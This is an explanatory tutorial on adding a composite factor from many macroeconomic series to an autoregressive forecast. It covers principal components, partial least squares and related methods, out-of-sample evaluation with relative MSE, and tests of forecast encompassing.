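# Adding one composite factor to an autoregressive forecast, and testing whether it adds information

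## Forecasting a series from its own past, and scoring the forecasts

Economists who forecast inflation, industrial production or employment usually start from an autoregression, a regression of the series on its own recent values. They can download more than a hundred other monthly series on jobs, orders, prices, interest rates and share prices, and have to decide whether to add anything from those series to the forecast, and in what form.

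A forecaster with many candidate predictors can condense them into a single weighted combination, called a composite factor or diffusion index, and add that one series to the regression. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson (2002) summarized as many as 215 US predictors with a handful of such indexes. They used inflation to illustrate the problem of choosing among predictors. Forecasters often predict inflation from the state of the real economy, which they could measure by the unemployment rate, capacity utilization or the gap in gross domestic product. The right choice is not obvious, and a forecaster who picks one measure discards the information in the others.

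Adding the factor gives a factor-augmented autoregression, with the plain autoregression as the benchmark. To find out whether the larger model improves on the benchmark, the forecaster can compare the size of the two models' errors. Another way is a test of forecast encompassing, which checks whether combining the two models' forecasts would improve on the benchmark's forecast alone.

*FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) introduced what is now the standard US data set for this work, with coverage that mimics the collections Stock and Watson had assembled earlier. The data set is free, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis updates it every month and handles revisions and discontinued series, according to the bank's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page. In June 2026 it held 126 series in eight groups, with data from January 1959 to March 2026, according to the *FRED-MD* page in the documentation for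 the forecasting package macroforecast.

### The autoregression

Call the series to be forecast the target, $y$. An autoregression with $p$ lags is

$$y_{t+1} = a + \phi_1 y_t + \phi_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of next month's value that the past does not predict. The forecaster estimates the coefficients by least squares, which means choosing the values that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, and then forecasts with $\varepsilon$ set to zero. The target is usually a growth rate, since the level of output drifts upward and theory for these regressions mostly assumes a series that does not. For industrial production, Stock and Watson took 1,200 times the monthly change in the logarithm, which is roughly monthly growth in percent at an annual rate.

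An extra lag can only lower the sum of squared residuals (SSR) in the estimation data, even when the lag is worthless, so fit alone cannot settle how many to use. An information criterion adds a charge for each coefficient. The Bayes information criterion (BIC) is

$$\text{BIC}(p) = \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{SSR}(p)}{T}\right) + (p+1)\,\frac{\ln T}{T},$$

with $T$ the number of observations. The forecaster computes it for every $p$ up to some maximum and keeps the $p$ with the smallest value. The Akaike criterion (AIC) is the same except that 2 replaces $\ln T$. With 240 months of data, one more lag has to cut the SSR by about 2.3% to survive BIC and by only about 0.8% to survive AIC, so BIC tends to give shorter autoregressions. Stock and Watson let BIC choose between zero and six lags. Zero is a real option: it makes the forecast a plain average of past growth.

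### Forecasting more than one step ahead

Most interest is in the next year rather than the next month, and there are two ways to get there. The iterated method estimates the one-month model, forecasts next month, feeds that forecast back in as if it were data, and repeats. The direct method estimates a separate regression for each horizon $h$,

$$y^{h}_{t+h} = a_h + \phi_{h,1} y_t + \dots + \phi_{h,p} y_{t-p+1} + \varepsilon^{h}_{t+h},$$

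where $y^h_{t+h}$ might be average growth over the coming $h$ months.

Iterating is the better method if the one-month model is right, because it uses the data more efficiently, but it compounds any error in the model. Suppose the true process has two lags, with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, and the forecaster uses only one. The fitted one-month coefficient will settle at about 0.71, so iterating twice gives today's value a weight of 0.71² ≈ 0.51 in the two-month forecast. The best single weight is 0.66. A direct regression estimates this weight, and with plenty of data its average squared error is about 4% lower than that of the iterated forecast.

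Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 US monthly series. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, especially at longer horizons. With four lags, the ratio of the direct method's mean squared error to the iterated method's averaged 0.99 at three months and 1.05 at 24 months. The exception was a group of 35 price, wage and money series. For these, the ratio at 12 months averaged 0.87 with four lags but 1.00 with 12 lags, which suggests that the shorter autoregressions had left out distant lags that mattered.

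Stock and Watson's 2002 forecasts are nevertheless direct. Iterating a model that contains a factor requires forecasting the factor too, which adds a second set of equations and many more coefficients to estimate. Their benchmark autoregression is also direct, so the two models are compared using the same method, but this may make the benchmark slightly too easy to beat. For series other than prices, wages and money, Marcellino and colleagues found that direct autoregressions with BIC lags had squared errors averaging 3% higher than iterated ones at 12 months and 7% higher at 24. A factor model that beats a direct autoregression of industrial production by 3% may therefore be no more accurate than an iterated autoregression.

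### Why not add every predictor separately?

Putting all the predictors into a least-squares regression, instead of combining them into one factor, fails because the forecaster has to estimate a coefficient for each one, and the estimation errors add up.

In a regression on $n$ uncorrelated predictors with variance one, estimated from $T$ observations, each estimated coefficient has a variance of about $\sigma^2/T$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error term. The error in each coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared forecast error, so together the errors add about $(n/T)\sigma^2$. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2004) gives 100 predictors and 20 years of monthly data as a realistic case. With $n = 100$ and $T = 240$, the addition is about 42% of $\sigma^2$, even if every predictor belongs in the equation.

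That figure is too low because it treats the predictors' correlations as known, when the regression has to estimate them from the same 240 months. If the predictors follow a normal distribution and next month's values are an independent draw from it, the exact addition is $n/(T-n-1)$ times $\sigma^2$, here 100/139, or 72%. To break even, the 100 predictors would have to explain about 42% of the variance that the autoregression leaves unexplained, compared with about 0.4% for a single added predictor.

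Even with all 126 series and all 807 months of FRED-MD, the same formula gives a penalty of about 19%, with only one coefficient per series. Twelve lags of each series would need 1,512 coefficients, more than there are months, so least squares would have no unique solution. Stock and Watson had the same problem in the 2004 comparison when they estimated on only the latest 120 months. They could not use all 131 predictors together, so they drew 60 at random for the least-squares forecasts.

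*Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2012) forecasts 143 US quarterly series over 1985–2008, estimating each forecast from about 100 quarters of data. Relative to a five-factor model, the median root mean squared error one quarter ahead was 1.110 for least squares on 50 regressors, which were weighted combinations of the raw series, and 1.007 for an autoregression with only four lags. The forecasts with 50 extra regressors were thus typically about 10% worse than those with none. The loss is smaller than the arithmetic alone would give for $n/T$ of one half, presumably because the extra regressors carried some information, though not enough to offset the error from estimating their coefficients.

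A single factor avoids most of this problem because its weights come from how the predictors move together, leaving only one coefficient to estimate by regressing the target on the factor. This helps only if the factor keeps the part of the predictors that matters for the target.

### Out-of-sample evaluation

A model's fit to the data used to estimate it is a poor guide to its forecasts, since the added factor can only improve that fit. The usual remedy is to replay history:

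1. Split the data into a first stretch of $R$ observations and a second stretch for which the forecaster will make $P$ forecasts.
2. Using only the first $R$ observations, choose the lags, build the factor and estimate both models.
3. Forecast the target with each model, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The benchmark's error is $e_1$ and the larger model's is $e_2$.
4. Move forward one period, redo everything in step 2 with the newly available data, and forecast again, until there are $P$ pairs of errors.

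In the 2002 study, the first forecast date was January 1970 and the data ended in December 1998. For growth over the next 12 months, the latest outcome known in January 1970 was growth since January 1969. The first regression therefore covered starting months from January 1960 to January 1969, which makes $R = 109$. The last forecast date was December 1997, so $P = 336$. These forecasts cover only 28 non-overlapping years. Consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 months, so their errors move together and they carry less information than 336 independent forecasts would.

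That design uses an expanding estimation window, often called recursive, which always starts in 1960 and gains a month at each step. A rolling window keeps a fixed length, such as the latest 120 months, by dropping the oldest month as it adds a new one. Rolling windows suit a relationship that changes over time because they drop old data that would be misleading. They also leave fewer observations for estimation, which hurts the larger model more, as the arithmetic above shows.

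Relationships between variables change often enough to matter. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, examined up to 43 variables from each of seven countries and found that a predictor's success in one period did not guarantee success in the next. They concluded that a significant in-sample test gave little or no information about whether the predictor had been reliable. They call the replay "pseudo" out-of-sample, which is apt because the researcher already knows what happened and usually works with revised figures that no forecaster had at the time. The 2002 study, for example, used data as they stood in May 1999.

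### Mean squared error and relative MSE

The standard score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors. Relative MSE divides the larger model's MSE by the benchmark's:

$$\text{relative MSE} = \frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum e_{2}^2}{\frac{1}{P}\sum e_{1}^2}.$$

Here is an invented case with four forecasts of growth, in percent.

| Period | Outcome | Benchmark forecast | $e_1$ | Larger model's forecast | $e_2$ |
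|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The squared errors sum to 7.5 for the benchmark and 4.5 for the larger model, so the MSEs are 1.875 and 1.125 and the relative MSE is 0.60. A relative MSE below one means the larger model did better. Squaring gives large errors most of the influence. The fourth period alone accounts for more than half of the benchmark's total. Some studies instead report the ratio of root mean squared errors, which is the square root of the relative MSE (0.77 here) and makes the same gain look smaller.

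A relative MSE below one can easily be due to chance, even with far more than four observations. In the 2002 study, the autoregression's root mean squared error for 12-month growth in industrial production was about 4.9 percentage points. A rival model built on 11 leading indicators had a relative MSE of 0.86, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 points. The standard error of that ratio was 0.27, so the apparent 14% reduction in MSE was only about half a standard error, even though the sample covered nearly three decades.

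### Nested models, size and power

Judging such a gain takes a formal test, and the form of the two models affects which test is valid. Written for one month ahead, the factor-augmented autoregression is

$$y_{t+1} = a + \phi_1 y_t + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p+1} + \beta F_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $F_t$ is the factor. Set $\beta = 0$ and the benchmark is what remains. Two models are nested when the smaller is the larger with some coefficients set to zero in this way. An autoregression of inflation and a regression of inflation on unemployment alone are not nested, since neither turns into the other by deleting terms.

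The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that $\beta = 0$ and the factor adds no information beyond the target's own past. The forecaster computes one number from the forecast errors and rejects the null if that number is more extreme than a critical value.

Size is how often a test rejects a true null. Econometricians check it by generating, say, 1,000 artificial data sets in which the factor is useless and running the test on each. A test with an intended size of 5% should reject in about 50 of them. If it rejects in 150, forecasters who rely on it will too often add useless factors. Power is how often a test rejects a false null, and econometricians measure it with the same kind of simulation, using data in which the factor does help. A test that almost never rejects will rarely add a useless factor but will also miss useful ones, so comparing two tests' power means little unless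 their sizes are about equal.

Nesting undermines the usual tests of equal accuracy because, when $\beta = 0$, the two models give the same forecast apart from estimation error. When the factor is useless, the larger model still has to estimate $\beta$, and the estimate will not be exactly zero, so the model's relative MSE will on average be slightly above one.

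## Turning many predictors into one composite factor

The term "diffusion index" has two meanings. The older kind averages scores across a set of series, such as employment in each of many industries. A series scores 100 if it rose this month, 50 if it stayed level and 0 if it fell, so growth of 0.1% counts as much as growth of 5%. Business-cycle analysts at the National Bureau of Economic Research developed such indexes to measure how widely an upswing or downturn had spread. Stock and Watson borrowed the name for their estimated factors, which also measure common movement but are weighted sums of the series themselves, with weights estimated from the data.

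### The factor model

The model behind the newer index splits every predictor into a shared part and a private part:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i F_t + u_{it}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N, \quad t = 1,\dots,T.$$

Here $x_{it}$ is predictor $i$ in month $t$, and $F_t$ is the factor, which has the same value for all $N$ predictors. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly predictor $i$ responds to the factor. The idiosyncratic part, $u_{it}$, is what remains, such as the effect of a strike in one industry or a sampling error in one survey. The forecaster observes only the panel of $N$ predictors over $T$ months, not the factor or the loadings.

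A simple average of the predictors shows how anyone can recover $F_t$ from such data:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{it} = \bar\lambda F_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_{it}.$$

If the idiosyncratic parts are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma_u^2$, the last term has variance $\sigma_u^2/N$. This variance shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows, while the term with the factor stays the same size. Suppose the factor and all the predictors have variance one and every loading is 0.5. The factor then accounts for 25% of the variance of any single predictor, 77% for an average of ten, and 97% for an average of 100.

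The idiosyncratic parts of real series are correlated, though. Two overlapping measures of factory output, for example, will share disturbances unrelated to the wider economy. If every pair of idiosyncratic parts in the example had a correlation of 0.1, the factor's share of the 100-series average would be 75%, and adding more series of the same kind could not raise it above 77%. The theory therefore allows some correlation, as long as it is weak enough that its effect on the average fades as $N$ grows.

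Most panels have more than one factor. In the 2002 study, six factors explained 39% of the variance of the 215 series. The first explained 13.7%, which corresponds to a typical loading of about 0.37. The first factor was mainly related to output and employment, and the second to interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilization. The fifth was the first to relate to inflation. A forecaster who keeps only the first factor is in effect using an index of real activity.

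### Pervasive and weak loadings

A factor is pervasive when it moves a substantial share of the panel, however large the panel becomes. In a one-factor model, this means the sum of squared loadings, $\sum \lambda_i^2$, grows in proportion to $N$. Boot and Keijsers (2025, *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*) describe intermediate cases where the sum grows like $N^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between zero and one. Loadings are strong when $\alpha = 1$ and weak when it is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a factor might move 10 of 100 series but only 20 of 400.

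When loadings are weak, the forecast improves more slowly as data are added. Boot and Keijsers derived bounds on the gap between a forecast that uses an estimated factor and one that uses the true factor and its true coefficient. If $N$ and $T$ grow together and loadings are strong, the bound falls like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many series and four times as many months. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it falls like $1/N^{1/4}$, and halving it takes sixteen times as many of each. With $\alpha$ at $1/3$ or below, the bound does not shrink.

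Principal components, the usual estimation method, relies on the factor explaining much more of the panel's variance than any pattern in the noise does. Groen and Kapetanios (2008), in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, cite a proof that the method fails when each loading shrinks as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of predictors, so that the sum of squared loadings stops growing as predictors are added. They also cite evidence that some data sets economists have used to illustrate strong factors may not contain them.

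It is hard to tell from forecasts how much this matters in practice. Boot and Keijsers compared principal components with ridge regression, which uses all the predictors but shrinks their coefficients toward zero, and with forecasts that average over random combinations of the predictors. On US macroeconomic data, principal components gave the better forecasts in only about 10% of cases when there were more months than series, and in nearly 40% when the estimation window had a third as many months as series. This agrees with their theory, in which the other two methods lose more accuracy when $T$ is small relative to $N$. But the theory does not explain why principal components did worse so often in the longer samples. Part of the reason may be that, in their simulations, principal components lost accuracy when loadings were weak, samples were small and the idiosyncratic parts were correlated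 over time.

### Principal components, step by step

Simple averaging gives every series the same weight, whether it follows the factor closely or barely responds to it. Principal components estimates the weights instead. For one factor, the procedure in the 2002 study is as follows.

1. **Transform each series so that it has no trend.** Stock and Watson took logarithms of most series that were not already rates or percentages, and then took the monthly change of most series. Two unrelated series that both drift upward are highly correlated, so without this step the first component would mostly be a trend.
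2. **Standardize.** Subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation. Principal components looks for variance, and a series in large units would otherwise dominate.
3. **Deal with outliers and gaps.** Stock and Watson deleted any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the series' median (the interquartile range is the span of the middle half of the values). Such values usually came from coding errors or events such as strikes. To fill the gaps, the forecaster starts with a guess, estimates the factor and loadings, replaces each missing value with its estimate $\hat\lambda_i \hat F_t$, and repeats until the results settle. This is a version of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It was needed for more than outliers, since only 149 of the 215 series covered the whole period.
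4. **Find the weights.** Compute the $N \times N$ correlation matrix $S$ of the series. The weights $w = (w_1,\dots,w_N)$ are those that give the weighted sum the largest possible variance, subject to $\sum w_i^2 = 1$. They solve $Sw = \mu w$ for the largest possible $\mu$, which makes $w$ the leading eigenvector of $S$ and $\mu$ its eigenvalue.
5. **Form the factor.** For each month, compute $\hat F_t = \sum_i w_i x_{it}$. Its variance is $\mu$, and it explains a share $\mu/N$ of the total variance of the panel.

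Stock and Watson show in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* that principal components also solves a least-squares problem, in which all the loadings $\lambda_i$ and factor values $F_t$ are chosen together to minimize $\sum_i\sum_t (x_{it} - \lambda_i F_t)^2$. So the composite is the single series that best reproduces the whole panel. The target enters the calculation only if the panel includes it, and then only as one series among many.

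The sign and scale of the factor are arbitrary. Doubling every value of the factor and halving every loading leaves each product $\lambda_i F_t$ unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. One computer program may therefore return a factor that rises in booms, while another returns one that falls in them. This does not affect the forecast, because the regression coefficient on the factor adjusts to compensate. However, joining the January value from one estimation to the February value from the next could distort the series, since the sign might have flipped. With two or more factors, the forecaster can also replace them with different mixtures of one another without changing the fit, which is why Stock and Watson declined to interpret individual factors in detail.

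### The factor-augmented autoregression

Adding the factor to the direct autoregression for horizon $h$ gives

$$y^{h}_{t+h} = a_h + \phi_{h,1} y_t + \dots + \phi_{h,p} y_{t-p+1} + \beta_h F_t + \varepsilon^{h}_{t+h}.$$

A factor can be highly correlated with future output and still have a $\beta_h$ of zero, if past output already contains the same information.

To forecast from month $T$, the forecaster first estimates the factor from the panel up to month $T$. The forecaster then regresses $y^h_{t+h}$ on a constant, the lags and $\hat F_t$ by least squares, using starting months up to $T-h$, and puts $\hat F_T$ and the latest values of the target into the fitted equation to get the forecast.

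In their out-of-sample evaluation, Stock and Watson restandardized the data, screened again for outliers and re-estimated the factors at every forecast date. Estimating the factor once from the whole sample would be quicker, but the weights for a 1975 forecast would then depend on how the series moved together in the 1990s.

In their article on principal components, Stock and Watson proved that the two-step forecast converges to the forecast from the true factor and true coefficients as $N$ and $T$ both grow, whichever grows faster. The result assumes pervasive factors, and it still holds if the loadings drift slightly over time, as long as large numbers of series do not shift together.

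With a finite panel, estimating the factor has a cost. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, split the difference in accuracy between the two models into two parts:

$$\text{MSE}_{\hat F} - \text{MSE}_{AR} = \left[\text{MSE}_{\hat F} - \text{MSE}_{F}\right] + \left[\text{MSE}_{F} - \text{MSE}_{AR}\right].$$

The second bracket is the effect of adding the true factor, and it cannot be positive if we ignore errors in the coefficients. The first bracket is the effect of using an estimate of that factor instead. A poor estimate can therefore make the larger model less accurate than the benchmark, even when the true factor adds information.

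Estimation error in the factors also affects the decision to include one at all. Groen and Kapetanios (2009), in *Model Selection Criteria for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, show that BIC tends to select too many factors because it treats them as observed data. Their modified version multiplies the penalty for each factor by $1 + T/N$ and leaves the penalty for a lag of the target unchanged. With 126 series ($N$) and 240 months ($T$), the penalty for a factor is about 2.9 times the penalty for a lag.

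### When more series make the factor worse

The averaging argument suggests using every available series. Boivin and Ng found two reasons why this can backfire, apart from the extra work.

Adding series can make a composite factor noisier. Suppose 20 series have the same loading and uncorrelated idiosyncratic parts, each with a variance of one. The noise in their average then has variance 1/20, or 0.05. Adding 20 series with the same loading but idiosyncratic variances of four raises this to 100/1,600, or about 0.063. Entering every series twice leaves the noise unchanged but adds no information. Macroeconomic panels contain many near-duplicates. In Boivin and Ng's panel of 147 US series, 115 had an idiosyncratic part whose correlation with that of another series exceeded 0.5, and for two of the stock-price indexes the correlation was 0.99.

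The other reason, which they call oversampling, matters more to a forecaster who wants only one composite. They simulated a target that depended on the second of two factors. A single composite of 20 series that responded to that factor gave an error measure of 0.28. Adding 20 series that responded more strongly to the other factor raised the error to 1.07, because the leading component then followed the wrong factor. Including a second component in the forecast lowered the error to 0.30, but a forecaster limited to one composite cannot do that.

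Boivin and Ng then tried smaller and reweighted panels on real data, forecasting eight US series 12 months ahead. To find near-duplicate series, they estimated factors, subtracted them, and looked at correlations among the remainders. They did this once with six factors and once with three. The table gives average forecast errors for four measures of real activity and four of prices, relative to those of a four-lag autoregression.

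| Panel used for the factors | Real, six removed | Prices, six removed | Real, three removed | Prices, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 147 series | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
| 33 series, chosen using the full sample | 0.723 | 0.811 | 0.937 | 0.819 |
| 33 series, chosen using past data only | 0.752 | 0.851 | 0.752 | 0.844 |
| All 147, near-duplicates given less weight | 0.719 | 0.811 | 0.743 | 0.810 |
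| 46 price, money and financial series | 0.632 | 1.045 | 0.632 | 1.045 |

The case for dropping series is weaker than it looks from the second row. The gain for real activity with 33 series turns into a large loss when the first step uses three factors instead of six. That row also depends on correlations from the full sample, which forecasters could not have known at the time. With past data only, the 33 series did about as well as all 147 for real activity and somewhat worse for prices, which is still notable for a panel less than a quarter of the size. Giving near-duplicates less weight helped a little with real activity under both versions.

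The last row is the clearest evidence of oversampling. Factors from 46 price, money and financial series forecast real activity much better than factors from the full panel did, but they forecast prices worse than the autoregression did. Lags of output already contain much of what other output series could add, and the same seems to be true of prices. In Stock and Watson's own comparison, however, forecasts were usually better with factors from all 215 series than with factors from only the 149 complete ones. The content of the added series seems to matter more than their number.

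### One factor for the panel, another for the target

A small example shows how a composite can summarize a panel well and still be of little use for the forecast. Take three standardized series. The first two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with the third:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two series are interchangeable, so their weights are equal. Writing the eigenvector as $(a, a, c)$ turns $Sw = \mu w$ into two equations, $1.8a + 0.2c = \mu a$ and $0.4a + c = \mu c$. Eliminating $a$ and $c$ gives $\mu^2 - 2.8\mu + 1.72 = 0$, whose larger root is about 1.89. The weights are about (0.67, 0.67, 0.30). The first two series have larger weights because they move together. The composite explains 1.89/3, or 63%, of the panel's variance.

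Regressing the target on its own lags leaves a residual, which is the part that a new predictor might explain. Suppose this residual has variance one and covariances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 with the three series. The third series is the useful one, but the principal component gives it the smallest weight, so the composite explains only about 4% of the residual's variance.

Partial least squares sets each weight in proportion to the series' covariance with the target. The weights here are (0.1, 0.1, 0.5), or about (0.19, 0.19, 0.96) when scaled so that their squares sum to one. The new composite explains only 46% of the panel's variance but 22% of the residual's. The maximum for any set of weights is 25%, which comes from using the third series alone. The first two series are correlated with the residual only because they are correlated with the third ($0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$), but partial least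 squares still gives them some weight because it computes each series' weight separately.

### Composites built for the target

Several methods use the target in this way. The more influence a method gives the target, the more likely the factor is to reflect chance correlations rather than useful ones.

To get a second composite by partial least squares, the forecaster regresses both the target and every predictor on the first composite, then repeats the calculation with the residuals. Groen and Kapetanios argued in 2008 that the method suits targets that depend directly on many individual series. They also proved that one such composite can achieve the best possible fit when the panel has only a weak factor, as long as $N$ is small relative to $\sqrt{T}$. This condition is hard to meet, since FRED-MD has 126 series and the square root of its 807 months is only about 28. A single composite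 is also not always as closely tailored to the target as in the example. If a few series matter but a strong factor drives the whole panel, the many modest covariances together outweigh the few large ones, and the composite is close to the ordinary factor.

Partial least squares carries a considerable risk of overfitting. With $N = 100$ predictors that are unrelated to the target and to one another, and $T = 240$ months of data, the sample covariances with the target will not be exactly zero, and the method gives each predictor a weight of whatever sign fits the past. The composite will explain about $N/(N+T)$ of the target's variance in the estimation sample, here 29%, but none out of sample. A principal component of the same predictors would typically explain about 0.4% in sample. Correlation among the predictors lowers the 29% figure because there are fewer independent patterns to fit,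 but it does not eliminate the overfitting.

*The Three-Pass Regression Filter* (Kelly and Pruitt, 2011) starts with a proxy, a variable driven by the factor that matters for the target. The first pass regresses each predictor on the proxy over time and keeps the slope. The second regresses each month's predictor values on those slopes, which gives the factor's value for that month. The third regresses the target on the factor. If the forecaster uses the target itself as the proxy and leaves out the constants in the first two passes, the result is partial least squares, with the same tendency to overfit. Choosing a proxy from economic theory reduces that risk, but the choice may be wrong. The second pass can use whichever series are available in a given month, so missing values don't require an EM algorithm.

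Kelly and Pruitt proved that the forecast converges to the best forecast possible from the true factors, even when factors irrelevant to the target dominate the panel. Principal components can handle this case too, but only if the forecaster keeps enough components to include the relevant one.

**Preselected predictors.** Bai and Ng proposed in 2008 keeping only the series that best predict the target and extracting principal components from those. The procedure is easy to explain and check. Kelly and Pruitt object that it works only if the irrelevant factors affect a fairly small part of the panel, and that each dropped series makes the factors less precise because fewer series are averaged. Selection also lets in false positives. A test at the 5% level will pass about five of 100 useless predictors, and a composite of those five will look more predictive in the estimation sample than it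 is.

In **scaled principal components**, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022, the forecaster regresses the target on each predictor alone, multiplies the predictor by its slope, and then extracts principal components from the rescaled series. Predictors with small slopes have little variance left, so they hardly affect the result. *Supervised Dynamic PCA* (2023) adds lags of each predictor to the first regression, and *A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) drops weak predictors before rescaling the others. Only the size of a slope matters, because the principal-components step undoes its sign. A factor built from useless predictors is therefore less likely to fit the target by chance than under partial least squares, although slopes that are large by chance still inflate some weights.

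The next table applies four sets of weights to the three-series example.

| Composite | Weights | Share of panel variance | Share of target residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | 0.67, 0.67, 0.30 | 63% | 4% |
| Equal weights | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 61% | 9% |
| Partial least squares | 0.19, 0.19, 0.96 | 46% | 22% |
| Scaled principal component | 0.01, 0.01, 1.00 | 36% | 25% |

These figures are calculated as if the covariances were known, which favors the last two rows. With 100 months of data, each estimated covariance would have a standard error of roughly 0.1, as large as two of the three covariances themselves. In an out-of-sample evaluation, estimating target-based weights on the full sample would also put information about the target's future values directly into the predictor. This leak is worse than the one caused by estimating principal components on the full sample.

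### Averages and published indexes

Equal weights cannot overfit because they are not estimated. Karabiyik and Westerlund (2019), in *Forecasting Using Cross-Section Average-Augmented Time Series Regressions*, sort the panel into blocks, such as prices or employment, and use the simple average of each block as a factor estimate. They do this partly because research on combining forecasts has found that equal weights often beat estimated ones.

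Unlike principal components, the method requires that a factor's loadings not cancel out in the averages. Employment rises and unemployment falls in an expansion, so the two might offset each other in an average, while principal components would give them opposite signs. The forecaster can prevent this cancellation by first reversing the sign of some series. The method also needs at least as many blocks as factors. With more blocks than factors, the coefficients on the averages become unreliable, but Karabiyik and Westerlund showed that the forecast still converges to the right value. Confidence intervals then tend to be too wide.

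A forecaster can also use an existing composite. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes its National Activity Index every month. The index grew out of a 1999 article in which Stock and Watson used the first principal component of 85 series on economic activity to forecast inflation. It is also a first principal component, which the bank explains is in effect a weighted average. The bank has already chosen the sign, so that positive values mean the economy is growing faster than its historical average rate. Zero means it is growing at that rate.

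The Chicago Fed's index also includes near-duplicates. Manufacturing output has a weight of 0.021, and total industrial production, durable manufacturing and manufacturing capacity utilization each have 0.020. Someone forecasting industrial production with the index would be using a composite that already includes the target.

The index saves the forecaster from building a panel. Its weights do not depend on the target, so it cannot overfit in the way partial least squares can. It is less convenient for backtesting, because data revisions change its past values and a strict backtest must use the version available at each forecast date.

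## What it means for one forecast to encompass another

The benchmark forecast encompasses the larger model's forecast when the best weighted average of the two gives the larger model's zero weight. The factor then adds no useful information to the target's own past. Relative MSE ranks the two forecasts, which is enough for choosing between them, but it doesn't show whether averaging them would be more accurate.

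### The combination weight

Let $f_1$ be the benchmark's forecast and $f_2$ the larger model's. Their combination is

$$f_c = (1-\lambda) f_1 + \lambda f_2.$$

The weights sum to one, so the combination is right on average whenever both forecasts are. Subtracting it from the outcome gives the combined error, $e_c = (1-\lambda)e_1 + \lambda e_2$, which rearranges to

$$e_1 = \lambda (e_1 - e_2) + e_c.$$

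This has the form of a regression, with the benchmark's error on the left and the combined error as the residual. The outcome cancels in the regressor $e_1 - e_2$, leaving $f_2 - f_1$, which the forecaster knows in advance. A positive $\lambda$ means that when the larger model forecasts higher growth than the benchmark does, growth tends to exceed the benchmark's forecast.

The best $\lambda$ minimizes the combined MSE,

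$$E[e_c^2] = E[e_1^2] - 2\lambda E[e_1(e_1-e_2)] + \lambda^2 E[(e_1-e_2)^2].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{E[e_1(e_1-e_2)]}{E[(e_1-e_2)^2]}.$$

The denominator is positive unless the two forecasts are always identical. So $\lambda$ is zero exactly when $E[e_1(e_1-e_2)] = 0$, which is the encompassing condition. If the errors average zero, the condition means that the benchmark's error is uncorrelated with the difference between the forecasts.

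The usual alternative hypothesis is $\lambda > 0$, so the test is one-sided. If $\lambda$ were negative, the combined forecast would be below the benchmark whenever the larger model's forecast was above it, which is hardly a reason to add the factor.

### Why equal accuracy is a different condition

Writing $e_2$ as $e_1 - (e_1 - e_2)$ and squaring it connects the two MSEs:

$$E[e_2^2] = E[e_1^2] + (1-2\lambda)\,E[(e_1-e_2)^2].$$

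The two forecasts have equal MSEs when $\lambda = 1/2$. A test of equal accuracy is therefore a test of $\lambda = 1/2$, while an encompassing test is a test of $\lambda = 0$. When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1/2, the larger model's forecast is less accurate than the benchmark, but combining the two is more accurate than using the benchmark alone.

Suppose the benchmark has an MSE of 1.00, the larger model has an MSE of 1.01, and their errors have a covariance of 0.98. Then $E[e_1(e_1-e_2)]$ is $1.00 - 0.98 = 0.02$, and $E[(e_1-e_2)^2]$ is $1.00 + 1.01 - 2(0.98) = 0.05$. The best combination gives the larger model's forecast a weight of $0.02/0.05 = 0.4$ and has an MSE of $1.00 - 0.02^2/0.05 = 0.992$. A forecaster who compared only the two models' MSEs would drop the factor and miss this improvement.

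Estimation error can produce exactly these numbers. The two forecasts differ by the factor's estimated contribution. Let the true part of that contribution have a variance of 0.02 and the error in estimating it a variance of 0.03, and let the part of the target that neither model can predict have a variance of 0.98. If the three are uncorrelated:

- The benchmark misses the true part, so its MSE is $0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00$.
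- The larger model captures the true part but adds the estimation error, so its MSE is $0.98 + 0.03 = 1.01$.
- The two errors have only the unpredictable part in common, so their covariance is 0.98.

The best weight is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, the true part's share of the gap between the forecasts. The larger model does worse alone because it adds the factor's estimated contribution in full, when adding 40% of it would be best. Without estimation error, the weight would be one. Pitarakis (2023) makes the same point about nested models in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*. If the extra predictors matter, the population value of $\lambda$ is one, because the larger model already contains everything in the smaller one.

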